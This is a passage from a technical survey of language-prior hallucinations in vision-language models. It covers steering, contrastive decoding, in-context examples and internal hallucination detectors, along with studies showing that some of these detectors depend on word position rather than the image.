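A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal states to change its behaviour. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues computed one from 200 recoloured objects and their ordinary versions, by averaging the states at one layer and taking the difference:

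$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{recoloured}} - \bar{h}_{\text{ordinary}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha d$$

They added it at every position, because adding it only at the last one had no effect. They also tried a finer tool, a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rewrite an internal state as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers strengthened the 50 features most associated with the recoloured pictures and weakened the 50 most associated with the ordinary ones. An autoencoder reproduces states imperfectly, so they added only the difference that their edit made:

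$$h' = h + \text{decode}(z') - \text{decode}(z)$$

Here $z$ holds the features before the edit and $z'$ the features after it. The table shows the results on 293 other recoloured objects.

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | With steering vector | Answers fixed / broken | With autoencoder features | Answers fixed / broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.0 | 87.4 | 6 / 2 | 88.1 | 6 / 0 |
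| InternVL2-8B | 83.6 | 87.0 | 16 / 6 | 87.4 | 14 / 3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.4 | 91.8 | 11 / 1 | 90.4 | 8 / 2 |

The largest gain, 3.8 points, is a net 11 pictures out of 293. Each model's result comes from the best of five layers, and if the researchers picked that layer using the same pictures, the true gains are probably smaller.

Steering worked best early in the network. In InternVL2, both methods added more than 3 points at layer 3 but at most 0.3 at the layer where the image's answer overtakes the prior's. Later heads may still have to read the colour from the image tokens, so changing those tokens early would affect what they read. But the vector points from ordinary objects towards recoloured ones, so steering might also make the model more likely to call a yellow banana blue. The tests wouldn't have shown this, because every picture contained a recoloured object.

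Vankadaru and DuTell checked for this kind of drawback on NaturalBench photographs that agreed or conflicted with the model's text-only answer. They shifted the internal states of three LLaVA models using the direction of the text-only answer.

| Change in accuracy (points) | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-1.5 | BakLLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting photographs | +2.9 | +13.6 | +13.5 |
| Agreeing photographs | −2.9 | −11.8 | −10.6 |
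| All photographs | −0.6 | −1.7 | −1.0 |

This is expected when an intervention pushes the model away from its text-only answer regardless of what the photograph shows. The push helps when that answer is wrong and hurts when it is right. Only about 40% of the photographs seem to have been conflicting ones, so the losses outweighed the gains. Steering attention towards the image had almost no effect on accuracy on the conflicting photographs.

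### Subtracting the prior from the output

Contrastive decoding leaves the network alone and corrects its output. In the version that *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) introduced, the model runs twice at each step, once with the image and once with a noisy copy. The noise should leave the model with little but its prior, which one then subtracts. For each candidate word $y$,

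$$z_{\text{contrast}}(y) = (1+\alpha)\, z(y \mid \text{image}) - \alpha\, z(y \mid \text{noisy image})$$

For the blue banana, the margin changes in the same way:

$$m_{\text{contrast}} = m + \alpha\,(m - m_{\text{noisy}})$$

Suppose "yellow" leads "blue" by 1 logit with the clear image and by 4 with the noisy one. With $\alpha = 1$, the margin of "blue" over "yellow" becomes $-1 + (-1 + 4) = 2$, so the model answers "blue".

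Subtraction can also promote absurd words, so the method's plausibility constraint allows only words whose probability with the clear image is at least some fraction $\beta$ of the top word's. If $\beta$ is 0.1, this excludes any word more than 2.3 logits behind the top word, so the method can't correct an error when the language prior has pushed the right word further behind than that.

The second run roughly doubled the time per token in Cheng and colleagues' measurements. *First Logit Boosting* (2026) adds that the correction acts on one step at a time and doesn't keep a long answer tied to the image. *ClearSight* (2025) points out that subtracting the language prior also disrupts the text's coherence. The prior supplies grammar as well as expectations such as bananas being yellow. If the noisy run gives an ordinary connecting word a higher probability than the clear run does, the subtraction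 penalises that word even though it fits. Some methods combine contrast with attention. In *MINT* (Wang, Yang and Zhou, 2025), the first run receives only the image tokens that get the most attention, and the second receives none.

### Do the benchmark gains come from the contrast?

Contrastive decoding became popular largely because it raised scores on POPE, where half of the correct answers are "yes". Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that these gains have nothing to do with hallucination. Using LLaVA-1.5-7B, they compared contrastive decoding with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely word, on two parts of POPE.

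| Decoding | COCO, random objects: accuracy (%) | "Yes" answers (%) | GQA, misleading objects: accuracy (%) | "Yes" answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, clear image | 87.1 | 39.2 | 80.9 | 54.0 |
| Greedy, noisy image only | 76.7 | 28.2 | 71.5 | 41.3 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 88.6 | 46.4 | 78.0 | 63.3 |

Given a noisy image, the model mostly says "no" rather than hallucinating more objects. Contrastive decoding subtracts the noisy-image output, which makes the model say "yes" more often. This helps on the first set, where the model said "yes" too rarely, and hurts on the second, where it already said "yes" too often. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt produced gains similar to those from contrastive decoding.

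Other reported gains come from comparisons with random sampling. If a model gives the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, sampling will produce the wrong answer about one time in eleven. The plausibility constraint prevents this error by removing "yes", even without any contrast. The baseline also affects the gains reported for newer methods. Cheng and colleagues report a rise from 83.3% to 90.3% on POPE's random objects for the same LLaVA model. If their questions are the COCO ones, greedy decoding alone accounts for more than half of that gain.

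*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended the criticism to captions. Most of the improvement from three contrastive methods came from greedy decoding. Replacing the contrastive adjustment with random noise of similar size left the scores unchanged or improved them.

Bendre and colleagues also tested whether the adjustment distinguishes hallucinated "yes" answers from correct ones. The AUROC was 0.523, close to chance, for visual contrastive decoding and 0.691 for self-introspective decoding, whose second run keeps only the least important image tokens. They conclude that the correction is unrelated to hallucination, but that is too strong for self-introspective decoding, which pushed correct answers towards "yes" by 3.11 logits on average and hallucinated ones by 1.61. Hallucinated answers should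 move away from "yes", but the gap between the two groups still widens, so a stricter threshold for "yes" might make some use of the adjustment.

Researchers with rival methods have found mixed results for contrastive decoding. For LLaVA-1.5's COCO captions, Cheng and colleagues found that it lowered the share with a hallucination only from 52.8% to 51.6%, and Fazli and colleagues found that it raised the share from 55.2% to 57.8%. Fazli and colleagues found a larger drop on AMBER's long descriptions, from 48.1% to 37.3%, but that comparison had no baseline with greedy decoding or with the constraint alone, so we can't attribute the drop to the contrast.

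### Showing worked examples

A plain instruction to trust the image hardly helped on VLMBias. Worked examples help much more. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 pictures, each with a question and its correct answer, before the real question. A question about a three-legged peacock might follow examples showing a five-legged dog and an ordinary parrot. The examples covered the possible answers equally and mixed altered pictures with ordinary ones where possible.

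The table shows how 16 examples changed the accuracy of two Qwen3-VL models, in percentage points.

| Task | 32B, altered pictures | 32B, ordinary pictures | 235B, altered pictures | 235B, ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting animals' legs | +32.6 | −7.0 | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Colour of an animal | +15.3 | −3.8 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Shape of a traffic sign | +12.3 | 0.0 | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction an object faces | +21.0 | −0.5 | +39.8 | +3.0 |
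| Spatial relation | +5.2 | −0.2 | +12.3 | +2.9 |
| All five | +15.1 | −1.6 | +27.2 | +2.9 |

These gains are far larger than those from steering, though the tests used different pictures and models. Models of about 30 billion parameters from five open families all improved. Smaller models gained less, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL got 11.5 points worse at judging the direction of unusually placed objects.

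Wang and colleagues conclude that the models could already get the answer from the image but the language prior overrode it, and that the examples redirect the models to the relevant part of the image. With the examples, attention moved from image tokens that decode to the subject, such as "peacock", to tokens that decode to the evidence, such as "leg". Blocking the subject tokens during the answer, without any examples, raised Gemma-4-31B's accuracy at counting legs from 40.9% to 58.8%. On all five tasks, this worked better than blocking random tokens.

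But the examples may also change the prior itself. Seeing several animals with the wrong number of legs could lead the model to assign a higher probability to another. In the odds formula for four and five legs, this would make the prior term less negative without the model reading the picture any better. It would also explain why accuracy fell on ordinary animals. Based on the counting results, the examples improve overall accuracy only when more than about 18% of the pictures show an unusual number of legs, and few photo collections contain that many. For colour and shape, however, the larger model lost no accuracy on ordinary pictures.

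Examples also can't supply a skill that the model lacks. When the task was to count 8 to 16 plain shapes, where there is no prior to overcome, examples didn't reliably help, and they lowered accuracy for some counts. Each example adds an image to the context, which uses more memory and time.

### Why it is easier to remove the image's influence

Vankadaru and DuTell find it far easier to make a model rely less on the image than to make it rely more. Their clearest evidence comes from editing the pictures. Blurring the object that contradicts the prior lowered the margin by 0.59 to 1.91 logits on average, depending on the model. Sharpening the object or raising its contrast did not raise the share of image wins by more than 0.8 points in any of nine models. Cropping the picture to the object lowered that share in eight of them, by up to 13.4 points. On a heavily blurred picture, however, restoring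 the object alone raised the share by 10 to 35 points.

Their explanation is that, on a clear picture, the visual evidence for the object already reaches the answer. A sharper picture of the blue banana adds no new information, and if the model still answers "yellow", the prior has outweighed the evidence. Breaking the route from image to answer at one point is enough to make the model answer from the prior. Making it answer from the image is harder, because the intervention has to add enough support for the right word to overcome the prior.

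The results for heads don't show the same imbalance. Ablating the image-writing heads reversed at most about a quarter of image wins, while amplifying them reversed up to a third of prior wins. The two interventions aren't directly comparable, because tripling a head's deviation is twice as large a change as removing it, but there is no sign that reliance on the image is harder to restore than to remove by changing these heads. Amplification is disappointing because it also damages answers that were already right.

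### Matching the remedy to the failure

Whether cropping helps depends on the cause of the error. Zooming in often corrects errors about small details, which need more image tokens. But on clear pictures of implausible scenes, cropping lowered the share of answers that followed the image over the language prior. The model mostly had the evidence already in these cases, and cropping removed the surroundings.

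Veikherman and colleagues tested whether a remedy's success depends on the diagnosed cause of the error. They used VELens to sort errors by whether the image tokens contained the evidence, then increased attention from every text token to the object's image tokens in every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors with detected evidence and 12% of the others. In one case, the answer changed from "wood" to "glass". Some corrections in both groups are probably luck, since any disturbance can switch a model from one option to another. Still, the difference suggests that increasing attention works better when the image tokens contain the evidence. The masking remedies in *Same Attention, Different Truths* also start from a diagnosis.

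Even with detected evidence, about three quarters of the errors remained. The experiment also used annotations of the object's location and the correct answer, and it counted the errors that the boost corrected but not the correct answers it might have spoiled. A deployed system would have to decide when to intervene without knowing the answer. Asking the question without the image shows how strong the prior is, but in Vankadaru and DuTell's models, prior strength and image clarity together gave an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.71 for predicting whether the answer would follow the image or the prior.

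## Which internal signals are used to detect hallucinations as a model runs?

Internal detectors use a model's residual stream, attention weights and attention-head outputs. Some estimate the risk of hallucination before the model writes anything, which leaves time to decline the question, but they can only flag the answer as a whole. Others score each word as the model writes it. Outsiders can't run any of these detectors on closed frontier models. Nearly all the results below come from open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters.

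### Before the first word

In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether an answer would contain a hallucination before the model began to write it. They asked eight open models 10,000 questions from six benchmarks and had GPT-4 judge the answers. On a sample of 200, GPT-4 agreed with the human consensus 97% of the time. Each probe is a small network that takes one vector from the model's single pass over the image and text and turns it into a risk score between 0 and 1.

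Probes usually worked best on the residual stream at the answer position. At the last layer, these probes reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 on seven of the models, but only 0.61 on FastVLM-7B. Probes on the vision encoder's average output, or on the last image token, averaged about 0.69. Running a probe takes 10 to 15 milliseconds, so a system could quickly identify risky questions and pass them to a stronger model.

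These scores may partly reflect how well the probe identifies the type of question. Models hallucinate more often on some benchmarks than on others, and the random 80/20 split put questions from the same pool into both training and testing. The main experiments did not test the probe on a benchmark left out of training or compare it with a probe given only the question's text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's hallucination rate ranged from 0.9% to 9.1% across four broad question types, so ranking questions by the rate for their type alone would give an AUROC of about 0.64.

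Two other results suggest that the probes use such shortcuts. The vision encoder's output contains no information about the question, yet a probe on it reached 0.79 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. That score could partly reflect how hard each picture is, but a chart or an optical illusion also reveals which benchmark it came from. In the same model, a probe at the answer position scored 0.86 after the first layer and 0.92 at the best layer. In Vankadaru and DuTell's patching experiments, evidence from the image reached the answer position mostly around three quarters of the way through the network, so the early score probably depends mainly on the question.

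The probes' average AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 within the four question types, compared with 0.87 for the pooled questions. The probes therefore do more than distinguish those types. But each type can mix questions from several benchmarks, so this check doesn't rule out that the probes detect which benchmark a question comes from.

Hallucinations were also rare, so even a probe with a high AUROC would raise many false alarms. Qwen2.5-VL-7B hallucinated on about 580 of the 10,000 questions. If a probe caught 75% of these and had a false-alarm rate of 10%, which is plausible for an AUROC of about 0.9, fewer than a third of its warnings would be correct.

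### Predicting an override

The mid-depth readout of Vankadaru and DuTell works while the model is computing the first word of its answer. It takes the residual stream at the answer position after an intermediate layer $\ell$ and compares two candidate answers:

$$r^{(\ell)} = (w_{\text{blue}} - w_{\text{yellow}}) \cdot h^{(\ell)}$$

This is essentially the margin computed with the logit lens, so it requires no training. Here $w$ is again a word's row in the output head.

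At layer 20 of 32, the readout predicted whether the image or the prior would determine the answer with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.83 on three LLaVA models. At the same relative depth in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it scored 0.58, close to chance. Image evidence reaches the answer position late in that model, but the readout did no better three quarters of the way through the layers (0.57). At that depth, it scored between 0.72 and 0.93 on the other ten models.

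The final margin almost determines the answer, so the readout at a given layer measures how far the decision has formed by that point. This is useful in practice because a few layers remain in which to intervene.

Predicting an override is a different task from finding a false statement. The readout needs both candidate answers in advance, and someone must already know what the image shows to label one of them as the image's answer. It also misses errors with other causes. Comparing "blue" with "yellow" won't detect that the model has misread the blue banana as purple or added a bench to a street that has none.

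Yes-or-no questions supply the two candidate answers automatically. On yes-or-no questions about ordinary photographs, the readout predicted whether the LLaVA models would follow the image with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.98, after correcting for each model's general tendency to answer "yes" or "no". But the evaluation used the correct answers to decide which answer the image supported. Without them, the readout can predict the model's answer but can't determine whether that answer is true.

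### Attention to the model's own text

A detector for captions has to judge individual words. SVAR does this by measuring attention to the image, whereas Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, measure attention to what the model has already written. Their idea is that a model that isn't using the image will infer further objects from its own earlier words. The Prelim Attention Score of the word at step $t$ is the share of first-layer attention that goes to earlier output, averaged over the $H$ heads:

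$$\text{PAS}_t = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \; \sum_{j \in \text{earlier output}} \alpha^{(1,h)}_{tj}$$

A higher score means a higher risk of hallucination. Across three 7-billion-parameter models and two photograph collections, its average AUROC was 0.850, compared with 0.803 for SVAR. The score needs no training and no extra passes through the model.

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues also tried a more direct but much more expensive test of whether a word depends on the image. They kept the caption so far, replaced the photograph with others, and compared the logits of the word $y$:

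$$D(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|} \sum_{I' \in \mathcal{I}} z(y \mid I', \text{earlier words}) \;-\; z(y \mid I, \text{earlier words})$$

Here $I$ is the real photograph and $\mathcal{I}$ is a set with one photograph for each object category, so COCO requires 80 extra passes. A high value means the word would be about as likely, or more likely, with other photographs. The average AUROC was 0.822.

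PAS surprisingly beats the direct test, even though it needs less computation. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues suggest that averaging over a limited set of photographs adds noise to the direct test. PAS may also benefit from word position, since attention to earlier output and hallucinations both tend to increase over a caption. Other first-layer measurements did about as well. On COCO, low attention to the instruction scored 0.847 and low attention to the start-of-text token 0.835, compared with 0.848 for PAS. A longer caption would reduce both kinds of attention, but neither has an obvious connection to inferring objects from earlier words.

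### Matching a word to part of the image

If a model wrote "dog" because it saw one, the word's internal state should resemble the state of some image patch. A method called the Contextual Lens therefore scores a word by its highest cosine similarity to any image token. *Beyond the Global Scores* uses the average over the $k$ most similar patches instead:

$$C_t^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{p \,\in\, \text{top } k} \cos\left(h_t^{(\ell)},\, v_p^{(\ell)}\right)$$

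Here $h_t$ is the word's state and $v_p$ is the state of patch $p$. The similarity is computed at every layer, and a low value suggests a hallucination.

GLSim, short for global-local similarity, combines similarity to particular image patches with similarity to the whole scene. In tests by Hoang-Xuan and colleagues, its average AUROC was 0.656, below the 0.719 for internal confidence. They were testing a competing method, so their comparison may not show GLSim at its best.

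The second score in *Beyond the Global Scores* measures how scattered the attention is. It keeps the 10% of patches with the most attention, groups neighbouring ones into regions and drops the smallest regions, which are often attention sinks. If $m$ is the attention in the remaining regions and $\hat{H}$ is the entropy of the attention outside the top 10%, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{dispersion} = (1-m)\,\hat{H}$$

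With $m = 0.6$ and $\hat{H} = 0.8$, the dispersion is 0.32. With $m = 0.1$ and $\hat{H} = 0.95$, it is 0.86, which suggests a hallucination. Unless the attention map is first rescaled to sum to one, $m$ also shrinks whenever the image as a whole gets less attention. The attention for a word late in the output could then look scattered even if it was as concentrated as for an earlier word.

A classifier trained on both scores from every layer reached an AUROC of 0.88 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.94 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B on descriptions of COCO photographs. On POPE, it reached only 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. POPE answers are "Yes" or "No" and don't name an object, so the researchers had to take the similarity from the object's name in the question.

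### Reading the output of every attention head

To capture what each head retrieved, and not only where it attended, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VIB-Probe*, collect the outputs of all heads in all layers for each generated token. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, that makes 131,072 numbers per token, enough for a classifier to find many accidental patterns. To limit this, an encoder first compresses the outputs $v$ into a short random vector $z$, and training minimises

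$$\mathcal{L} = \text{prediction error} + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid v)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of $z$ for this token and a fixed normal distribution. It penalises the encoder for letting $z$ depend on the input, so the encoder is pushed to keep only information that improves the prediction. A linear classifier then turns $z$ into a risk score.

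The average AUROC over four models was 0.959 on POPE, 0.845 on AMBER's questions, 0.750 on COCO captions, and 0.867 on M-HalDetect, a set of annotated image descriptions. The bottleneck may add little, since DHCP, an earlier classifier based on attention patterns, scored within two points on all four benchmarks.

One can't rank detectors by comparing scores from different papers. VIB-Probe does very well on POPE and moderately on captions, while the reverse is true of the local grounding scores. On POPE with LLaVA-1.5-7B, DHCP scored 0.949 in the study by Zhang and colleagues and 0.69 in *Beyond the Global Scores*. The two studies must have differed in the samples, the labels or the training of the classifier, and those differences affected the score more than most of the reported improvements do.

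### Combining internal evidence with position

Position and repetition predict hallucinations, so a detector could use them as explicit inputs. But a classifier may then learn these easy clues and neglect the internal signals. To avoid this, Zohrabi and colleagues train two models in HaloProbe.

The first classifier uses the attention of individual heads, the vision-language model's confidence in its output, and the word's position and repetition count. Its training data are balanced so that half of the words with any given position and repetition count are hallucinated, which prevents those two features from predicting the label by themselves. Its output, $f$, is the probability that the word is correct under this artificial balance. The second classifier uses only position and repetition count and is trained on data in its natural proportions. Its output, $g$, is the probability that the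 word is correct given those two features.

Because of the balance, the odds $f/(1-f)$ measure only how strongly the internal signals $x$ favour a correct word over a hallucinated one, given its position and repetition count $e$:

$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{correct}, e)}{p(x \mid \text{hallucinated}, e)}$$

Bayes' rule multiplies this ratio by the natural odds, $g/(1-g)$, which gives

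$$P(\text{correct} \mid x, e) = \frac{fg}{fg + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

Suppose the internal signals suggest that an object word is hallucinated, with $f = 0.3$, but the word comes early, where 90% of object words are correct ($g = 0.9$). The probability that the word is correct is then $0.27/(0.27 + 0.07) = 0.79$. For a late word with the same internal signals and $g = 0.5$, the probability is only 0.30.

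On LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions, HaloProbe reached an AUROC of 0.935 and an accuracy of 90%, though labeling every word correct would already score about 84%. The published precision of 92.5% and recall of 95.8% treat correct words as the positive class. These figures imply that HaloProbe catches about 60% of hallucinated words, and that about three quarters of the words it flags are hallucinated.

### Choosing among captions

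A detector can improve captions without changing anything inside the model. Zohrabi and colleagues have the model sample five possible continuations of about 20 tokens, keep the one with the best score, and repeat until the caption ends. The score of a continuation is

$$S = n_{\text{hal}} + p_{\text{hal}} - 0.1\,(n_{\text{corr}} + p_{\text{corr}})$$

where $n_{\text{hal}}$ and $n_{\text{corr}}$ count the object words that HaloProbe considers hallucinated and correct, $p_{\text{hal}}$ and $p_{\text{corr}}$ add up its confidence in those judgements, and lower is better. A continuation with one flagged object therefore usually loses to one that names fewer objects but has no flags.

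Alternatively, the model finishes its caption and GPT-5 removes the flagged objects. The table shows the percentage of captions with a hallucinated object.

| Model | Ordinary beam search | Selection with HaloProbe | Greedy decoding | Greedy decoding, then removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 52.0 | 25.2 | 51.6 | 17.6 |
| Shikra | 44.2 | 19.6 | 53.0 | 15.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.6 | 10.3 | 30.6 | 11.8 |
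| Qwen3-VL | 25.8 | 15.6 | 24.8 | 12.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 34.6 | 15.0 | 31.6 | 16.6 |

F1, which also reflects how many real objects the captions mention, fell by at most 0.1 points, so the captions didn't improve just by leaving objects out, which is how some of the attention boosts improved them.

The internal signals seem to contribute less to HaloProbe's results than position and repetition do. Without the attention of individual heads, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucination rose from 25.2% to 26.4% with selection, and from 17.6% to 20.0% with removal. Without position and repetition, it rose to 29.2% and 37.4%, respectively.

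### Access, labels and cost

| Detector | Acts | Reads | Labels needed | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALP | Before the first word | Residual stream at one layer | 8,000 judged answers | A small network |
| Mid-depth readout | During the first word | Residual stream at one layer | None, but two candidate answers | Almost none |
| PAS | At each object word | First-layer attention | None, except to set a threshold | About 2 GB of memory |
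| Local grounding scores | At each object word | Attention and states at all layers | Object words from about 3,600 photographs | A small classifier |
| VIB-Probe | At each token | Outputs of all heads | Labelled tokens | A small network |
| HaloProbe | At each object word | Attention of individual heads, output confidence | Object words from 2,500 photographs | Two small networks |

Most of these detectors add little computation as the model runs, but selecting captions with HaloProbe requires the model to generate five continuations for each one it keeps. Labeling is the larger burden, because a new model has different internal states and its detector needs new training data. The logit-lens consistency check and PAS don't need this training.

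The detectors for object words also need a way to identify which words name objects. The caption studies usually use a fixed list of categories, such as COCO's, but a deployed system would have to identify the object words itself.

### A shared test in 2026

*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with a broader task, in which 27 teams had to mark the exact characters of each hallucination and classify the error in English, French, Italian and Chinese answers. The answers came from five open models and from people who had inserted errors deliberately. One measure was the rank correlation between the probability a system gave each character of being hallucinated and the share of annotators who had marked it. Another was the overlap between the system's marks and the annotators', calculated as the number of characters marked by both divided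 by the number marked by either.

The best systems averaged 0.58 on correlation and 0.51 on overlap, 30 to 40 points above the baselines. One of the baselines used changes in a model's internal states. Disagreement among annotators keeps the highest achievable scores low. According to Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026), in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, 80 to 86% of the hallucinated characters were marked by only one of three annotators.

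Ehsan and colleagues came first in French, Italian and Chinese with a committee of five vision-language models that mark errors in the text. They also trained probes on the internal states of Qwen3-VL, so the two methods can be compared directly. The scores below are averages over the four languages on examples held out from training.

| System | Correlation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Committee, at least two of five models agree | 0.50 | 0.45 |
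| Best single model in the committee | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Best probe | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The probe performs nearly as well as the best single model and needs only one pass through an 8-billion-parameter model, whereas the committee needs five passes through large models. Adding probes to the committee didn't help, because they made much the same mistakes.

However, these probes use Qwen3-VL's internal states while it rereads a finished answer, usually one that another model wrote. They therefore don't monitor a model as it writes, and can't use the states that produced the hallucination. Such a probe would also work on a closed model's answers, but it can't show whether that model used the image. Ehsan and colleagues say it is unclear whether their probes reveal anything about how hallucinations arise or merely exploit surface features of the language.

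## Do these detectors read the image or a shortcut?

Some detectors rely mostly on a shortcut. SVAR and PAS, which measure amounts of attention, respond mainly to how late a word comes in the caption, at least in LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. Detectors that compare a word with the contents of image patches depend more on the image. Plain output probabilities also depend more on the image, but they usually score lower.

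Most of the evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who ran seven detectors on captions that six open models wrote for 5,000 COCO photographs. Five of the detectors use internal signals (internal confidence, the Contextual Lens, GLSim, SVAR and PAS). The other two use only output probabilities: negative log-likelihood, which is high when the model gave its chosen word a low probability, and entropy, which is high when the probability was spread over many words. They scored only the first mention of each object, which removes the effect of repetition.

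### A detector that ignores the image

The token position baseline counts the tokens before a word in the caption and treats later words as riskier. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Score | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.500 | 0.214 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.703 | 0.410 |
| Entropy | 0.719 | 0.422 |
| Contextual Lens | 0.732 | 0.434 |
| Internal confidence | 0.762 | 0.481 |
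| GLSim | 0.795 | 0.493 |
| PAS | 0.812 | 0.487 |
| SVAR | 0.813 | 0.504 |
| Word position | 0.797 | 0.455 |
| Word position divided by caption length | 0.805 | 0.490 |

Position has a higher AUROC than three of the five internal detectors. Dividing position by the caption's length improves the result a little, but this can only be done once the caption is finished. The comparison gives the internal detectors a slight advantage, because for most models the researchers chose layers and other settings using 500 labelled photographs, while position has no settings to choose.

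The models differ in a way the averages don't show. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, position had an AUROC of 0.832, nearly the same as the 0.834 for PAS, the best internal detector. In Qwen3-VL-8B, SVAR had an AUPRC of 0.505, compared with 0.372 for position, so SVAR must carry some information beyond position in that model.

### Moving a word without changing it

Two scores can agree because both track the truth, so a high correlation with position doesn't prove that a detector relies on it. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the position of words directly. Suppose "bench" appears in the fifth sentence of a caption. They deleted the sentences before it and recomputed the score for the same word and photograph. Deleting sentences also removes what they said, so in a second version they replaced them with filler of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." The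 filler removes the content but keeps the word roughly where it was. The share of the change that comes from position is then, in effect,

$$\text{share} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{delete}} - \Delta_{\text{replace}}}{\Delta_{\text{delete}}}$$

If deleting the sentences lowers a score by 1 and replacing them lowers it by 0.07, position accounts for 93% of the change. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 20% of the change for the Contextual Lens, 67% for GLSim, 93% for SVAR and 98% for PAS.

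These are shares of the change in a score, not of a detector's accuracy. For the attention scores, the result also follows largely from the formulas. With fewer earlier words, PAS sums less attention, and SVAR rises because less text competes with the image for attention. The output-probability detectors' scores moved in the opposite direction or hardly at all. Without the earlier sentences, a word often looked more suspicious to these detectors, presumably because no earlier text had made it more probable.

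### Putting a grey image behind the caption

Chen and colleagues tested whether the detectors need the photograph by replacing it with a plain grey image, keeping the original caption and labels, and recomputing every score. If a detector relies on the image, its scores should show no support for any object and should separate real objects from hallucinated ones only at chance level.

Internal confidence and the two output-probability scores fell to about chance or below. The Contextual Lens and GLSim ended slightly above chance in most models. SVAR and PAS barely changed in the two LLaVA models and InstructBLIP, so nearly all of their useful signal there was available without the photograph. Among the newer models, SVAR did lose accuracy in Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, as did PAS in InternVL2-8B. But detectors don't reliably depend more on the image in newer models, since SVAR depended on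 it less in Qwen3.5-9B than in Qwen3-VL-8B.

A detector that keeps its accuracy when the image is replaced with a grey one clearly fails this test. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because a grey rectangle is an unusual input and might disrupt the detector's score for reasons other than the missing image content.

### Asking for small objects first

Position probably works because models tend to name large, conspicuous things before small, doubtful ones. Chen and colleagues reversed this order by asking for the smallest and least obvious things first. They then compared scores on the objects that appeared in both the ordinary and reordered captions.

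In LLaVA-1.5-13B, hallucinations now came much earlier. SVAR and PAS fell nearly to chance, below the three detectors that use the contents of image patches. The effect was smaller in Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4. When the prompt instead asked for the most obvious objects first, position divided by caption length had the highest average AUROC of all, at 0.818.

Someone who can't see well might ask about small obstacles before asking about the furniture. A detector tuned on ordinary captions could then fail without any sign of it.

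### Which hallucinations the internal detectors catch

Chen and colleagues also used the grey image to sort hallucinations. They fed each finished caption back to the model with the grey image and checked whether the model still predicted the hallucinated word at the same place. If it did, they counted the hallucination as language-based, and otherwise as image-sensitive.

In LLaVA-1.5-13B, every internal detector beat both output-probability scores on the language-based group, by 0.12 to 0.24 in AUPRC. On the image-sensitive group, the output probabilities matched the best internal detector and beat some of the others by up to 0.11.

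This could happen in two ways. A detector that reads the image can detect that nothing in it matches the "bench" the model inferred from a street scene, but if a round shape led the model to write "bowl", the same shape will also mislead the detector. A detector that relies on position could show the same pattern, since it only catches errors that build up as the text goes on. Output probabilities may do relatively well on image-sensitive errors because an unclear shape leads the model to spread probability across several words, whereas a word that fits the text well gets a high probability even if it is wrong.

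The division is only approximate, because the earlier words of the caption stay in place and contain facts the model took from the photograph. A word the model still predicts with the grey image may therefore depend on the photograph through those earlier words.

### Combining the signals

The detectors make different mistakes, so a combination can do better than any one of them. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on scores from 5,000 other labelled photographs, adding the detectors in groups. The results are for LLaVA-1.5-13B, where chance is 0.23.

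| Scores in the combination | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Word position | 0.51 |
| + SVAR and PAS | 0.53 |
| + Contextual Lens and GLSim | 0.61 |
| + Internal confidence | 0.66 |
| + Negative log-likelihood and entropy | 0.71 |

SVAR and PAS added almost nothing to position. Internal confidence, which uses the logit lens, and the output probabilities each contributed 0.05 even though they were added last, so they carry information that the other scores lack. This is notable for the output probabilities, which are among the weakest detectors on their own and don't require access to the model's internals.

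How much each signal contributes differs between models. In Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4, SVAR and PAS added a good deal to position, while the output probabilities added less. The combination still includes position, so it would presumably lose some of its advantage on captions that start with small objects.

### How often would an alarm be right?

A user sees alarms, not AUROC. If a share $h$ of object mentions are hallucinated, and a detector catches a share $r$ of them while wrongly flagging a share $f$ of the real ones, then the share of alarms that are right is

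$$\text{precision} = \frac{h\,r}{h\,r + (1-h)\,f}$$

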